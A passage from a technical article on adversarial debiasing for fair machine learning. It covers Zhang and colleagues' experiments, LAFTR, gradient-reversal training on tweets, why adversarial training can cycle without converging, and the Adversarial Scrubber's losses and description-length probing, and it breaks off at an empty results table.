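Zhang and colleagues' toy experiment draws a group $r$, 0 or 1, at random as the protected attribute. It then draws a hidden quantity $v$ from a normal distribution with mean $r$ and generates two noisy measurements of $v$, called $u$ and $w$. The predictor receives $r$ and $u$ and has to predict whether $w$ is positive.

An ordinary logistic regression learned roughly $\sigma(0.7u + 0.7r)$. With a discriminator for demographic parity, it learned $\sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6)$. The weight on $r$ turned negative because $u$ averages 1 higher in group 1, and subtracting $r$ cancels the difference. The distribution of $u - r$ is the same in both groups, so the score is independent of $r$.

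This case is easy because the two groups' measurements differ only in their mean, which even a simple discriminator can detect. The solution gives a member of group 1 a lower score than a member of group 0 with the same $u$, which some people would call discrimination in itself.

In another experiment, the predictor completed word analogies and could remove one direction $w$ from its output vector. The protected attribute $Z$ was a continuous value, the correct answer's component along a "gender direction". Training against the discriminator raised the overlap between $w$ and the gender direction from 0.08 to 0.55. For "he is to she as doctor is to", the top completions changed from nurse and nanny to nurse and obstetrician. But if the gender direction has length one, removing $w$ from a vector that points along it still leaves about 70% of the gender component ($1 - 0.55^2$).

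### Census income: equal error rates, unequal predictions

Zhang and colleagues tested debiasing for equality of odds on the UCI Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The predictor was a logistic regression, and $Z$ was sex. At first, training ran into local minima, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds. Training went better when $\alpha$ grew as the square root of the step number $t$ and the predictor's step size shrank in proportion to $1/t$.

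| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 to 1.1. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant, but the test set had only 590 high-earning women, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the false negative gap extends to about 5 points.

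The model identified only two more high-earning women than before (327, up from 325). The gaps closed mostly because it missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly classified 193 more women as high earners.

The predictions still reveal something about sex. According to the paper's counts, the debiased model predicts a high income for 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women. Equality of odds permits this because a larger share of men than women in the data have high incomes. Removing all information about $Z$ from the output requires demographic parity instead.

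### A fair output from a leaky network

All three propositions apply only to the output $\hat Y$. A hidden layer can still store $Z$ when $\hat Y$ is independent of it, as in the first section's example with separate coordinates for sentiment and race.

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, achieve the same fairness without changing the original model. They trained a second model to adjust its predictions and compared this method with a version of adversarial debiasing built on boosted decision trees. With both methods tuned to give the groups roughly equal rates of favourable predictions, accuracy on the Adult dataset was 77.95% for the adjuster and 78.02% for adversarial debiasing. The differences on two other datasets were even smaller. If the original model were a neural network, its hidden layers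 would leak exactly as much about the protected attribute after the adjustment as before.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, measured leakage from hidden layers directly. They trained networks on health records, with age above or below 70 as $Z$, and then trained an attacker to predict the age group from the frozen representations. The attacker's accuracy was 78.7% both when the network had no fairness objective and when it was trained with a discriminator that received only the output and the true label. Always guessing the larger group would be about 74% accurate.

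### Moving the discriminator to the representation

Madras and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator the representation $U$ itself. In their system, LAFTR, the discriminator outputs a guess $h(U)$ of 0 or 1 and maximises

$$A(h) = P(h(U)=1\,|\,Z=1) - P(h(U)=1\,|\,Z=0)$$

They proved that the value for an optimal discriminator, $A(h^*)$, is at least as large as the parity gap of every yes-or-no classifier $c$ that uses only $U$. The discriminator can copy $c$ ($h = c$) if $c$ accepts group 1 more often, or output the opposite ($h = 1 - c$) if $c$ accepts group 0 more often. In both cases $A(h)$ equals the parity gap of $c$, and an optimal discriminator does at least as well.

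If $A(h^*)$ is 0.05, a company that buys the representation can't use it to build a classifier with a parity gap above 0.05, even if the company intends to discriminate. A classifier can reach this bound. For the first section's toy representation, the bound is 0.6, and the classifier that outputs $U$ has a parity gap of 0.6.

For equality of odds, the discriminator also receives $Y$, and the objective sums its advantage among people with each label. The same proof works if the discriminator chooses separately for each label whether to copy or reverse $c$. The optimal value then bounds the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. Edwards and Storkey's *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) already gave a similar bound for parity, based on how well a class of classifiers can tell the groups apart.

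The bound needs an optimal discriminator $h^*$. Training produces some $h$ with $A(h) \le A(h^*)$, so a low $A(h)$ at the end of training doesn't limit any predictor's parity gap. This is also a problem in practice. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports that adversarial training on a synthetic problem, run with 100 random seeds, rarely produced a representation that hid the attribute.

Madras and colleagues also argue against training the discriminator with cross-entropy when the groups differ in size. In their example, 95% of people are in group 0, and $U$ is a single bit. A discriminator trained with cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of 3% when $U = 0$ and 40% when $U = 1$. Its best guess is therefore always group 0, so its advantage is zero. Yet a classifier that outputs $U$ has a parity gap of 0.37. As in the first section's 80/20 example, the leakage is undetectable only from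 the guesses, since the cross-entropy loss is 0.032 nats below $H(Z)$. The example still shows that a small leakage in nats can allow a large parity gap.

### Do later classifiers inherit the fairness?

Madras and colleagues tested this on the health records. They froze encoders trained with the equality-of-odds objective, then trained ordinary classifiers on top to predict ten kinds of insurance claim not used to train the encoders. LAFTR gave the smallest equality-of-odds gap on seven of the ten tasks and, on average, a gap about 20% smaller than that of a classifier trained directly on the data. A discriminator on the output did not give a similar general improvement.

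But some gaps stayed large. On one task, the two error-rate gaps summed to 0.44, down from 0.51. The attacker's accuracy fell only to 76.1%, although equality of odds allows some leakage if age is correlated with the task label.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect equality of odds to transfer. *Impossibility results for fair representations* considers two different tasks on the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates. It proves that no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equality of odds on both. Tasks with exactly opposite labels, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", are a trivial exception. The guarantee fails because a perfect classifier for the first task could also be used for the second, where it would have to satisfy equality of odds too.

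### How adversarial debiasing compares now

Zhang and colleagues' method is still in use, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) includes an information sheet for the version in the fairness toolkit AIF360. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared it with seven other conventional methods on data about income (Adult), reoffending (Compas) and credit card default (Credit). These are its average gaps over three random splits of the data:

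| Task | Parity gap, before | Parity gap, after | Opportunity gap, before | Opportunity gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.218 |
| Adult, race | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.077 | 0.107 |
| Compas, sex | 0.284 | 0.348 | 0.221 | 0.269 |
| Compas, race | 0.287 | 0.137 | 0.236 | 0.113 |
| Credit, sex | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Credit, age | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

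The method lost little or no accuracy and had the smallest parity gap of all eight methods on three of the tasks. But on Adult it narrowed the parity gap by widening the opportunity gap, and for sex on Compas it made both gaps wider than they were without debiasing.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports much worse results for a related adversarial method on Adult, with a parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points. Penalizing the parity gap directly in the task loss reduced it to 1.3 points, with slightly higher accuracy. Madras and colleagues had pointed out that an optimal discriminator on the output amounts to this kind of penalty. If only the output has to be fair, it makes sense to try the penalty first, because it needs no second network and is easier to train.

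A penalty on the output doesn't remove the protected attribute from the representation, but there are non-adversarial methods for that too. Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, trained an encoder with a loss that rewards high and equal task accuracy across groups. On the Adult dataset, an attacker recovered gender less accurately from their representation than from those of LAFTR and two other adversarial methods. The attacker still reached about 60% balanced accuracy in the better configurations, compared with 50% for guessing.

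## Gradient reversal on tweets: a discriminator at chance and an attacker above it

When the discriminator takes the representation as input, the encoder and the discriminator need opposite gradients from the same loss. Many systems get them from a *gradient-reversal layer*, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Elazar and Goldberg used this layer in the tweet classifiers from the first section, and their experiments show how far the discriminator's score can be from a new attacker's.

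### One backward pass for both players

Ganin and Lempitsky were working on *domain adaptation*, in which a network learns from labelled examples of one kind, such as synthetic images of road signs, and then has to classify unlabelled examples of another kind, such as photographs. Their $Z$ is the kind of example, or domain. They wanted the representation to have the same distribution in both domains, so that a classifier trained on the first would also work on the second.

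The gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator and has no weights of its own. A training step works like this:

1. On the forward pass, the layer copies $U$ to the discriminator unchanged. The task classifier and the discriminator both make their predictions.
2. On the backward pass, the discriminator's weights receive the ordinary gradient of $L_{\text{disc}}$, so the step lowers the discriminator's loss.
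3. The gradient then continues towards the encoder, and the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$. The same step therefore moves the encoder's weights in the direction that raises the discriminator's loss.

With $\theta$ for the encoder's weights, $\phi$ for the discriminator's and $\eta$ for the step size, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{disc}}), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{disc}}$$

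Standard software can run this as if it were training a single network. In this version, $\lambda$ affects only the encoder. In the longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by $-1$ and $\lambda$ weights the discriminator's whole loss, so a small $\lambda$ also slows the discriminator's training.

A drawback of gradient reversal is that the discriminator gets only one step for each step of the classifier, whereas Louppe and colleagues gave theirs 500. Ganin and Lempitsky also raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 towards 1, because the discriminator's gradients are noisy early in training.

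Gradient reversal worked well for its original purpose. A network trained on plain handwritten digits correctly classified 57.5% of digits on photographic backgrounds, and gradient reversal raised this to 81.5%. Training directly on labelled digits with photographic backgrounds gave 98.9%.

Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that their procedure "converges to a saddle point", meaning an equilibrium in which the encoder and the task classifier count as one player, but they didn't prove it. They also treated a high discriminator error as a sign of success. This is fairly harmless in domain adaptation, where the goal is accuracy on the second domain and some leftover information about the domain may do no damage. If $Z$ is a person's race, however, the goal is to remove information about it, so leaving some behind is a failure.

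### Two collections of tweets

Elazar and Goldberg took their race data from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. They kept only tweets whose race label was predicted with more than 80% confidence. For gender and age they used PAN16, which has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators labelled these users by hand from their LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs. The two age groups were 18–34 and 35 or over.

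The task labels came from the tweets themselves. For the sentiment task, Elazar and Goldberg labeled tweets by whether they contained happy or sad emojis, then deleted the emojis. For the mention task, they labeled tweets by whether they mentioned another user, then deleted the user names. Both attribute groups were equally common under each task label, so guessing the attribute would be right 50% of the time.

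The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet one word at a time, and $U$ was its final state, a vector of 300 numbers. The task classifier, the discriminator and the attacker each had one hidden layer of 300 units. The attacker trained on the same tweets as the discriminator. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst possible scenario for the attacker, since the encoder had learned to remove the attribute from those same tweets.

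### 49% and 56%

For sentiment and race, the discriminator's accuracy on 10,000 development tweets dropped early in training and then fluctuated around 50%. After 50 epochs it was 49.0%, while an attacker trained on the frozen output of the same encoder reached 56.0%. These figures come from the paper's text and differ by 7.0 points, but the paper's results table gives a gap of 5.0, which would put the discriminator at 51.0%, also at chance.

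| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no discriminator | Task accuracy, with one | Attacker, no discriminator | Attacker, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the attacker's lead over guessing in every case. For race in the sentiment task, the lead fell from 14.5 points to 6.0. But for gender it fell only from 10.1 to 8.5, so a developer who relied on the discriminator would have believed the gender information was gone when most of the attacker's advantage remained.

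With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about half a point, so 56.0% isn't luck. The leakage it shows is small, though: guessing a balanced attribute correctly 56% of the time implies at least 0.007 nats out of a possible 0.693. Some tweets are much more exposed than the average. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and looked for tweets to which at least nine of the ten attackers gave the same label. They found 946, including "Naw im cool", and the label was correct for 776 of them (82%).

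The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the discriminator but outperformed it. Better weights therefore existed for the discriminator, which was almost certainly not at its best response. This means training hadn't reached an equilibrium, so theorems about equilibria don't apply to these encoders.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous discriminators

An obvious fix is to strengthen the discriminator. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units, values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5, and ensembles in which the encoder had to defeat several discriminators with different random starting weights. The table shows the attacker's accuracy with the original discriminator and with the best setting of each kind:

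| | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator, 300 units, $\lambda = 1$ | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger discriminator | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other $\lambda$ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Best ensemble | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting brought the attacker down to chance, even though the table reports the best of several runs, chosen after the fact. Enlarging the discriminator or raising $\lambda$ didn't reliably reduce leakage either. On age, the attacker scored 54.3% against a discriminator with 500 hidden units but 60.2% against one with 5,000, which is higher than with no discriminator. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 increased the leakage of race to 60.2%, and with $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment classifier didn't learn its task.

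On race, five discriminators gave the best result, with the attacker at 54.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for two. But larger ensembles made training less stable. With five discriminators, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten the encoder never learned the task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried deeper discriminators, dropout, periodically resetting the discriminator's weights, and training it before the encoder began to respond. None of these methods helped, and neither did combining them. A later section covers how a discriminator's capacity limits the guarantee.

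They then made the data more realistic by correlating race with sentiment, so that one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, because otherwise it could have guessed race from sentiment alone. Its accuracy was 73.5% without a discriminator, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Every larger discriminator did worse than the original, leaving attackers with 63.8% to 69.4% accuracy. Because race helps to predict sentiment here, Xie and colleagues would call the equilibrium competing, and even ideal training could leave some leakage.

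Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between an unprotected encoder and the one trained against five discriminators to find where the race information was stored. The attacker scored 59.3% with the protected recurrent network and unprotected word vectors, and 67.8% with the opposite combination, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent network. The word vectors contributed too. Tweets that the attackers consistently labelled the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which they were evenly split, perhaps because rare words get too few updates during training for the encoder to neutralise them.

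### Overfitting and new samples

Overfitting alone doesn't explain the gap, because the encoder left protected information even in the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracies ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race in the mention task. If the encoder had removed the protected information from its training tweets, the attackers would have done no better than chance.

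They also tested the race attacker on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in training the encoder. It did better there, at 59.7%.

The results for gender and age are less secure. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Elazar, repeated the PAN16 experiments with a new test set that shared no authors with the training set. The attackers were right 53.5% of the time for age and 53.7% for gender. Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to other collections of text, where accuracy was 55.1% for age on blogs, 52.6% for gender on tweets by 100 new authors, and within two points of 50% everywhere else. Attackers on the unprotected encoder transferred just as badly, with accuracy for age falling from 67.9% to about 51% or less.

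Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned correlations specific to one sample, and that such correlations wouldn't bias the model's decisions on new data. Their finding is a good reason to test attackers on new authors and new sources, but it doesn't show that the representations are private. They trained all their attackers on PAN16, and someone with labelled blogs could train an attacker on those instead. Barrett and colleagues also didn't retest race, where the original evidence was strongest.

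### A discriminator at chance that is nowhere near equilibrium

A model with two weights shows how a discriminator can score at chance while $U$ reveals everything. Let $Z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the encoder output $U = aZ$, where $a$ is its only weight. The discriminator also has one weight, $w$, and gives the group $Z=+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-wU})$. There is no task. Since $Z^2 = 1$, the loss is the same for everyone:

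$$L_{\text{disc}} = \log(1 + e^{-aw})$$

If $a \neq 0$, anyone who knows the sign of $a$ can read $Z$ from the sign of $U$, so the leakage is the full 0.693 nats. The only equilibrium is $a = w = 0$. If $a \neq 0$, the discriminator can always lower its loss by moving $w$ further in the direction of $a$. If $a = 0$ but $w \neq 0$, the encoder can raise that loss by giving $a$ the opposite sign from $w$.

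Now let both players follow their gradients continuously, with $\lambda = 1$. Write $s = 1/(1+e^{aw})$ for the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong group. The discriminator descends its loss and the encoder ascends it:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = as, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -ws$$

The distance from the equilibrium then never changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 + w^2) = 2a(-ws) + 2w(as) = 0$$

The weights move around a circle for ever. Here is half a lap, starting from $a=1$ and $w=0$:

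| $a$ | $w$ | Discriminator's accuracy | Discriminator's loss | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% | 0.474 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| −0.71 | 0.71 | 0% | 0.974 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the first row, the discriminator is at chance and its loss is exactly $H(Z)$, but $U$ completely determines $Z$. As the discriminator learns the code, the encoder shrinks $a$ to zero and then changes its sign, which reverses the code. This is the same swap of symbols that ruled out an equilibrium in the earlier example with a one-bit $U$. The leakage is zero only at the two moments in each cycle when $a = 0$.

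On a smaller circle, such as $a^2 + w^2 = 0.04$, the discriminator's loss always stays between 0.683 and 0.703. This would look like success on a training curve, but a new attacker would still get every case right. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because $a^2 + \lambda w^2$ then stays constant and the circle becomes an ellipse.

Real training takes finite steps, and a gradient-reversal layer updates both players at once. One such step gives

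$$(a - \eta s w)^2 + (w + \eta s a)^2 = (a^2 + w^2)(1 + \eta^2 s^2)$$

The cross terms cancel and the remaining factor is always greater than 1, so the weights spiral outward for any step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $s$ near one half, $a^2 + w^2$ grows by about 0.25% per step, so it doubles from 1 to 2 in roughly 300 steps.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, describe the same dynamics in the Dirac-GAN, a minimal model of a generative adversarial network. They prove that continuous training circles the equilibrium and that simultaneous steps move away from it at every learning rate. When the generator and discriminator updated in turn, they observed stable cycles with no sign of convergence.

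The model shows that neither chance accuracy nor a loss of $H(Z)$ is evidence of an equilibrium. None of this proves that the tweet encoders were circling. They also had a task to learn, and their discriminators may have lagged behind.

### When gradient play converges

Cycling also occurs outside this model. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad family of learning rules keeps returning close to earlier states in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all available strategies. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends such results to a large class of games that are neither convex nor concave.

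For gradient reversal specifically, Acuna and colleagues worked out a condition for convergence near an equilibrium. Close to it, the updates pull the weights inward at some rate $\rho$ and rotate them at some rate $\omega$. If rotation is stronger than the pull, training converges only when

$$\eta < \frac{2\rho}{\omega^2 - \rho^2}$$

In their three-player example, $\rho = 3$ and $\omega \approx 99$, so the learning rate must be below about 0.0006. (The paper gives 0.0062, which doesn't match its own formula.) In the circling model $\rho = 0$, so no learning rate is small enough. The result also assumes that training starts near an equilibrium with a strictly positive pull. Acuna and colleagues say this assumption may not hold in practice and is hard to check.

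Their remedy is a Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the gradient at least twice per step to follow the continuous path more closely. It raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% on a synthetic-to-real image task, but they did not measure leakage. In the circling model, the second-order version would cut the outward drift near the equilibrium from 0.25% per step to under 0.0002%, but the continuous path is still a circle.

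Penalising the discriminator changes the path itself. Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence for a penalty on the discriminator's squared slope, which in this model is $w^2$. Adding $\tfrac{\gamma}{2} w^2$ to the discriminator's loss gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 + w^2) = -2\gamma w^2$$

so the weights spiral inward. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) reports the same pattern for a newer loss function, which circles without a penalty and converges locally with one. But for privacy, getting close isn't enough. An encoder with $a = 0.001$ still reveals $Z$ completely, unless something adds noise to $U$.

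Unusual step sizes can also stop the circling. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, study the game $\min_x \max_y xy$, which the circling model resembles near its equilibrium. They prove that gradient steps fail to converge if the step sizes are never negative, are constant, or are always equal for the two players. They instead alternate between two steps. In the first, $x$ uses step size $h$ and $y$ uses $-h$, and in the second they switch. After both steps, $x$ and $y$ have each shrunk to $1 - h^2$ times their starting values. They prove that a variant of this schedule converges for smooth convex–concave problems, but the losses of neural encoders are not convex–concave.

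Some application papers state a convergence proof for gradient reversal. *FAST-CAD* (2025), on diagnosing strokes, concludes that training converges to a saddle point if the gradients are bounded and the two players learn on different timescales, among other conditions. But Mescheder and colleagues found that different timescales didn't make their example converge. Proofs of this kind usually need the discriminator's best weights to change continuously with the encoder's, and in the circling model no best $w$ exists unless $a = 0$. Before relying on such a proof, a developer has to check its assumptions for the network in question, which is usually harder than training an attacker.

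### Training a new attacker

*Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) cites Elazar and Goldberg and recommends freezing the representation and continuing to train the discriminator on it. In the circling model this works at once, because once $a$ is fixed at any nonzero value, gradient descent moves $w$ in the right direction and the discriminator's accuracy rises to 100%. In a larger network, it's safer to also train a new attacker from random weights, since the old discriminator may be stuck in a poor local optimum.

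Two recent speech papers also test for leakage after training. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) uses gradient reversal to hide which of 146 listeners a representation comes from. It measures the remaining identity information with a new probe on the frozen representation rather than with the discriminator's accuracy. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) trains separate discriminators for gender, age and accent through reversal layers, then tests the finished embeddings for leakage of all three.

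A larger adversarial weight $\lambda$ seems to help in some settings. Unlike in the tweet experiments on race, the new attacker's balanced accuracy in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* usually fell as $\lambda$ rose, though that attacker was only a logistic regression.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) reused the DIAL tweets with a newer encoder, the language model BERT. They trained several kinds of non-linear attacker on each representation and reported the accuracy of the best one. After fine-tuning BERT on the task, they compared five earlier removal methods, including the Adversarial Scrubber. Even with the best of the five, attackers predicted race with accuracy 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 points above chance in the sentiment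 task. Their own method directly minimises a kernel-based measure of dependence between $U$ and $Z$, so no discriminator has to keep up with the encoder. It brought the attackers close to chance on both tasks with little loss of task accuracy.

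## The Adversarial Scrubber: architecture, losses and results

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built the Adversarial Scrubber (AdS) without gradient reversal. It uses a separate network to remove the protected attribute and trains that network with two new losses. They tested AdS on eight datasets and proved that it converges without leakage under certain conditions, which the next section examines.

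### Four networks and two updates

The system has four parts:

- The **encoder** is the pretrained language model BERT. It turns a text into a vector $e$.
- The **scrubber** has two layers and turns $e$ into the representation $U$.
- The **task classifier** has a single layer and predicts $Y$ from $U$.
- The **discriminator** also has a single layer and predicts $Z$ from $U$.

The discriminator never receives $e$ as input. Training changes both the encoder and the scrubber but doesn't require $e$ to be free of $Z$, so a developer who reuses the encoder without the scrubber loses part of the protection.

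As Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues lay it out, training alternates between two updates:

1. The encoder and scrubber compute $U$ for a batch of texts. The discriminator predicts $Z$ and takes a gradient step to lower its cross-entropy loss. Only the discriminator's weights change.
2. With the discriminator's weights fixed, the encoder, scrubber and task classifier take a joint step to lower the scrubber's loss.

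A gradient-reversal layer gives both players the same loss with opposite signs. Separate updates allow the scrubber to have a loss of its own:

$$L_{\text{scrub}} = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 H(d(U)) + \lambda_2\, \delta(d(U))$$

Here $d(U)$ is the discriminator's list of probabilities, one for each group. The *entropy loss* uses the entropy of that list, $H(d) = -\sum_z d_z \log d_z$, which is highest when every group has the same probability. The scrubber lowers this loss by raising the entropy.

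The *δ-loss* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the person's true group:

$$\delta(d(U)) = m^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}_{\text{gumbel}}(d(U))$$

The vector $m$ has a 1 for the true group and 0 elsewhere, so it picks out that group's entry. The Gumbel softmax adds random noise to the discriminator's raw scores before converting them to probabilities, which makes the result resemble a single sampled guess. The example below omits the noise.

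### One binary example

Suppose $Z$ has two groups and the discriminator gives a person's true group a probability of 0.9. The scrubber then changes $U$ until that probability is 0.1. The table also includes 0.5, the value for a discriminator that can't tell:

| Probability of true group | Discriminator's loss | Entropy of its output | δ-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
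| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 0.1 |

The entropy is the same whether the discriminator gives the true class a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, because it depends only on how confident the discriminator is, not on whether it's right. The δ-loss and the penalty under gradient reversal, which is minus the discriminator's loss, both keep falling as that probability falls.

We can also compare how hard each loss pushes. Write $p$ for the probability of the true group and consider its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Gradient reversal pushes the log-odds down with strength $1-p$, the δ-loss with strength $p(1-p)$, and the entropy loss with strength $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

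| Probability of true group | Gradient reversal | Entropy loss | δ-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 down | 0.20 down | 0.09 down |
| 0.5 | 0.50 down | none | 0.25 down |
| 0.1 | 0.90 down | 0.20 up | 0.09 down |

Gradient reversal is weakest when the discriminator is confidently right, which is when the most protected information remains to be removed, and strongest when the discriminator is already wrong. The entropy loss instead pushes the discriminator's predicted probability towards 0.5 from either side.

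If the discriminator were always at its best response, the choice between these losses would hardly matter. Its output would be the true posterior, and the average entropy of that output would be $H(Z|U)$, the same quantity that gradient reversal is meant to raise. The average δ-loss would be $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_z p(z|U)^2\big]$, which is also lowest when $U$ and $Z$ are independent. The choice becomes important only when the discriminator falls short of its best response, as it almost certainly did in the tweet experiments.

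### Naming the opposite group

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that the δ-loss fails for binary attributes. The discriminator ends up predicting the opposite group, so the representation still encodes the attribute.

The last row of the example shows why. The discriminator gives everyone's true group a probability of 0.1, so it's wrong about every person and the δ-loss is close to its minimum. But reversing its answers gives everyone's correct group, so $U$ still leaks the full $H(Z)$. A new attacker trained on labelled examples would immediately learn the correct mapping.

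The discriminator's next few updates will correct this mistake, but the δ-loss then rewards the scrubber for swapping the groups again, as gradient reversal did in the two-weight model. The entropy loss doesn't reward a swap, because swapping the groups leaves the entropy unchanged.

Using both losses together weakens the problem without removing it. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, the part of the scrubber's loss that concerns $Z$ is $p - H(p)$. It is lowest at $p = 1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$, not at 0.5. In general, the scrubber's preferred value is

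$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda_2/\lambda_1}}$$

so any positive weight on the δ-loss favours a discriminator that leans towards the wrong group, and a consistent lean is informative.

The δ-loss has the same flaw with three groups, even though a wrong prediction no longer implies a single right answer. The loss reaches zero if the discriminator assigns probability 0 to the true group and 1/2 to each of the other two, but the true group can then always be identified as the one with probability 0.

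With the entropy loss, the scrubber can still make the discriminator uncertain by moving information about $Z$ to a part of $U$ that the discriminator hasn't yet learned to use. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the discriminator adapts and on what a single-layer network can detect.

### Description length: how hard is Z to extract?

Besides the attacker's accuracy and F1, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported *minimum description length* (MDL), a measure from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). MDL is the number of bits it takes to send someone the labels if they already have the representations.

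Alice knows $U$ and $Z$ for $n$ people, and Bob knows only $U$. Without using $U$, Alice can send each label with $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of groups. If $U$ helps to predict $Z$, she needs fewer. In the *online code*, she sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first block, the labels of people 1 to $t_1$, without compression.
2. Both of them train the same attacker on everything sent so far.
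3. She uses that attacker's probabilities to compress the next block, and they repeat from step 2 until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\,\big|\,u_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the attacker after training on the first $t_i$ people and $t_S = n$. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time. An attacker that does well after a few examples gives a short code.

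Description length is meant to separate a real pattern from one the attacker has memorised. In one test, a classifier predicted either each word's part of speech or a tag assigned to that word at random. With the lowest layer of a language model as input, accuracy was higher for the random tags, 96.3% against 93.7%. But their description length was much longer, 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten classifier settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and description length never did.

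For privacy, a short code is stronger evidence than a long one. Voita and Titov point out that the mutual information limits the compression, so a code shorter than $nH(Z)$ bits on average implies leakage, but a longer code doesn't imply less leakage. Suppose 1,000 people belong to two equal groups, and $U$ allows an attacker to be right 80% of the time once it has learned the pattern. Each label then takes 0.72 bits instead of 1. If the attacker learns the pattern from the first 100 people, the total is 750 bits. If it needs 500 people, the total is 861. The leakage and the finished attacker's accuracy are the same in both cases. The longer code only means that the attacker needed more data, which a company with millions of users has.

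### Results

The eight datasets are five dialogue collections (Funpedia, Wizard, ConvAI2, LIGHT and OpenSub), a set of short biographies, and two tweet collections, DIAL and PAN16. On the dialogue data, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that the scrubber reduced leakage and often improved task accuracy.

For race on DIAL, with sentiment as the task, they trained attackers on both the encoder's output and the scrubber's:

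| Representation | Attacker's F1 for race | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|
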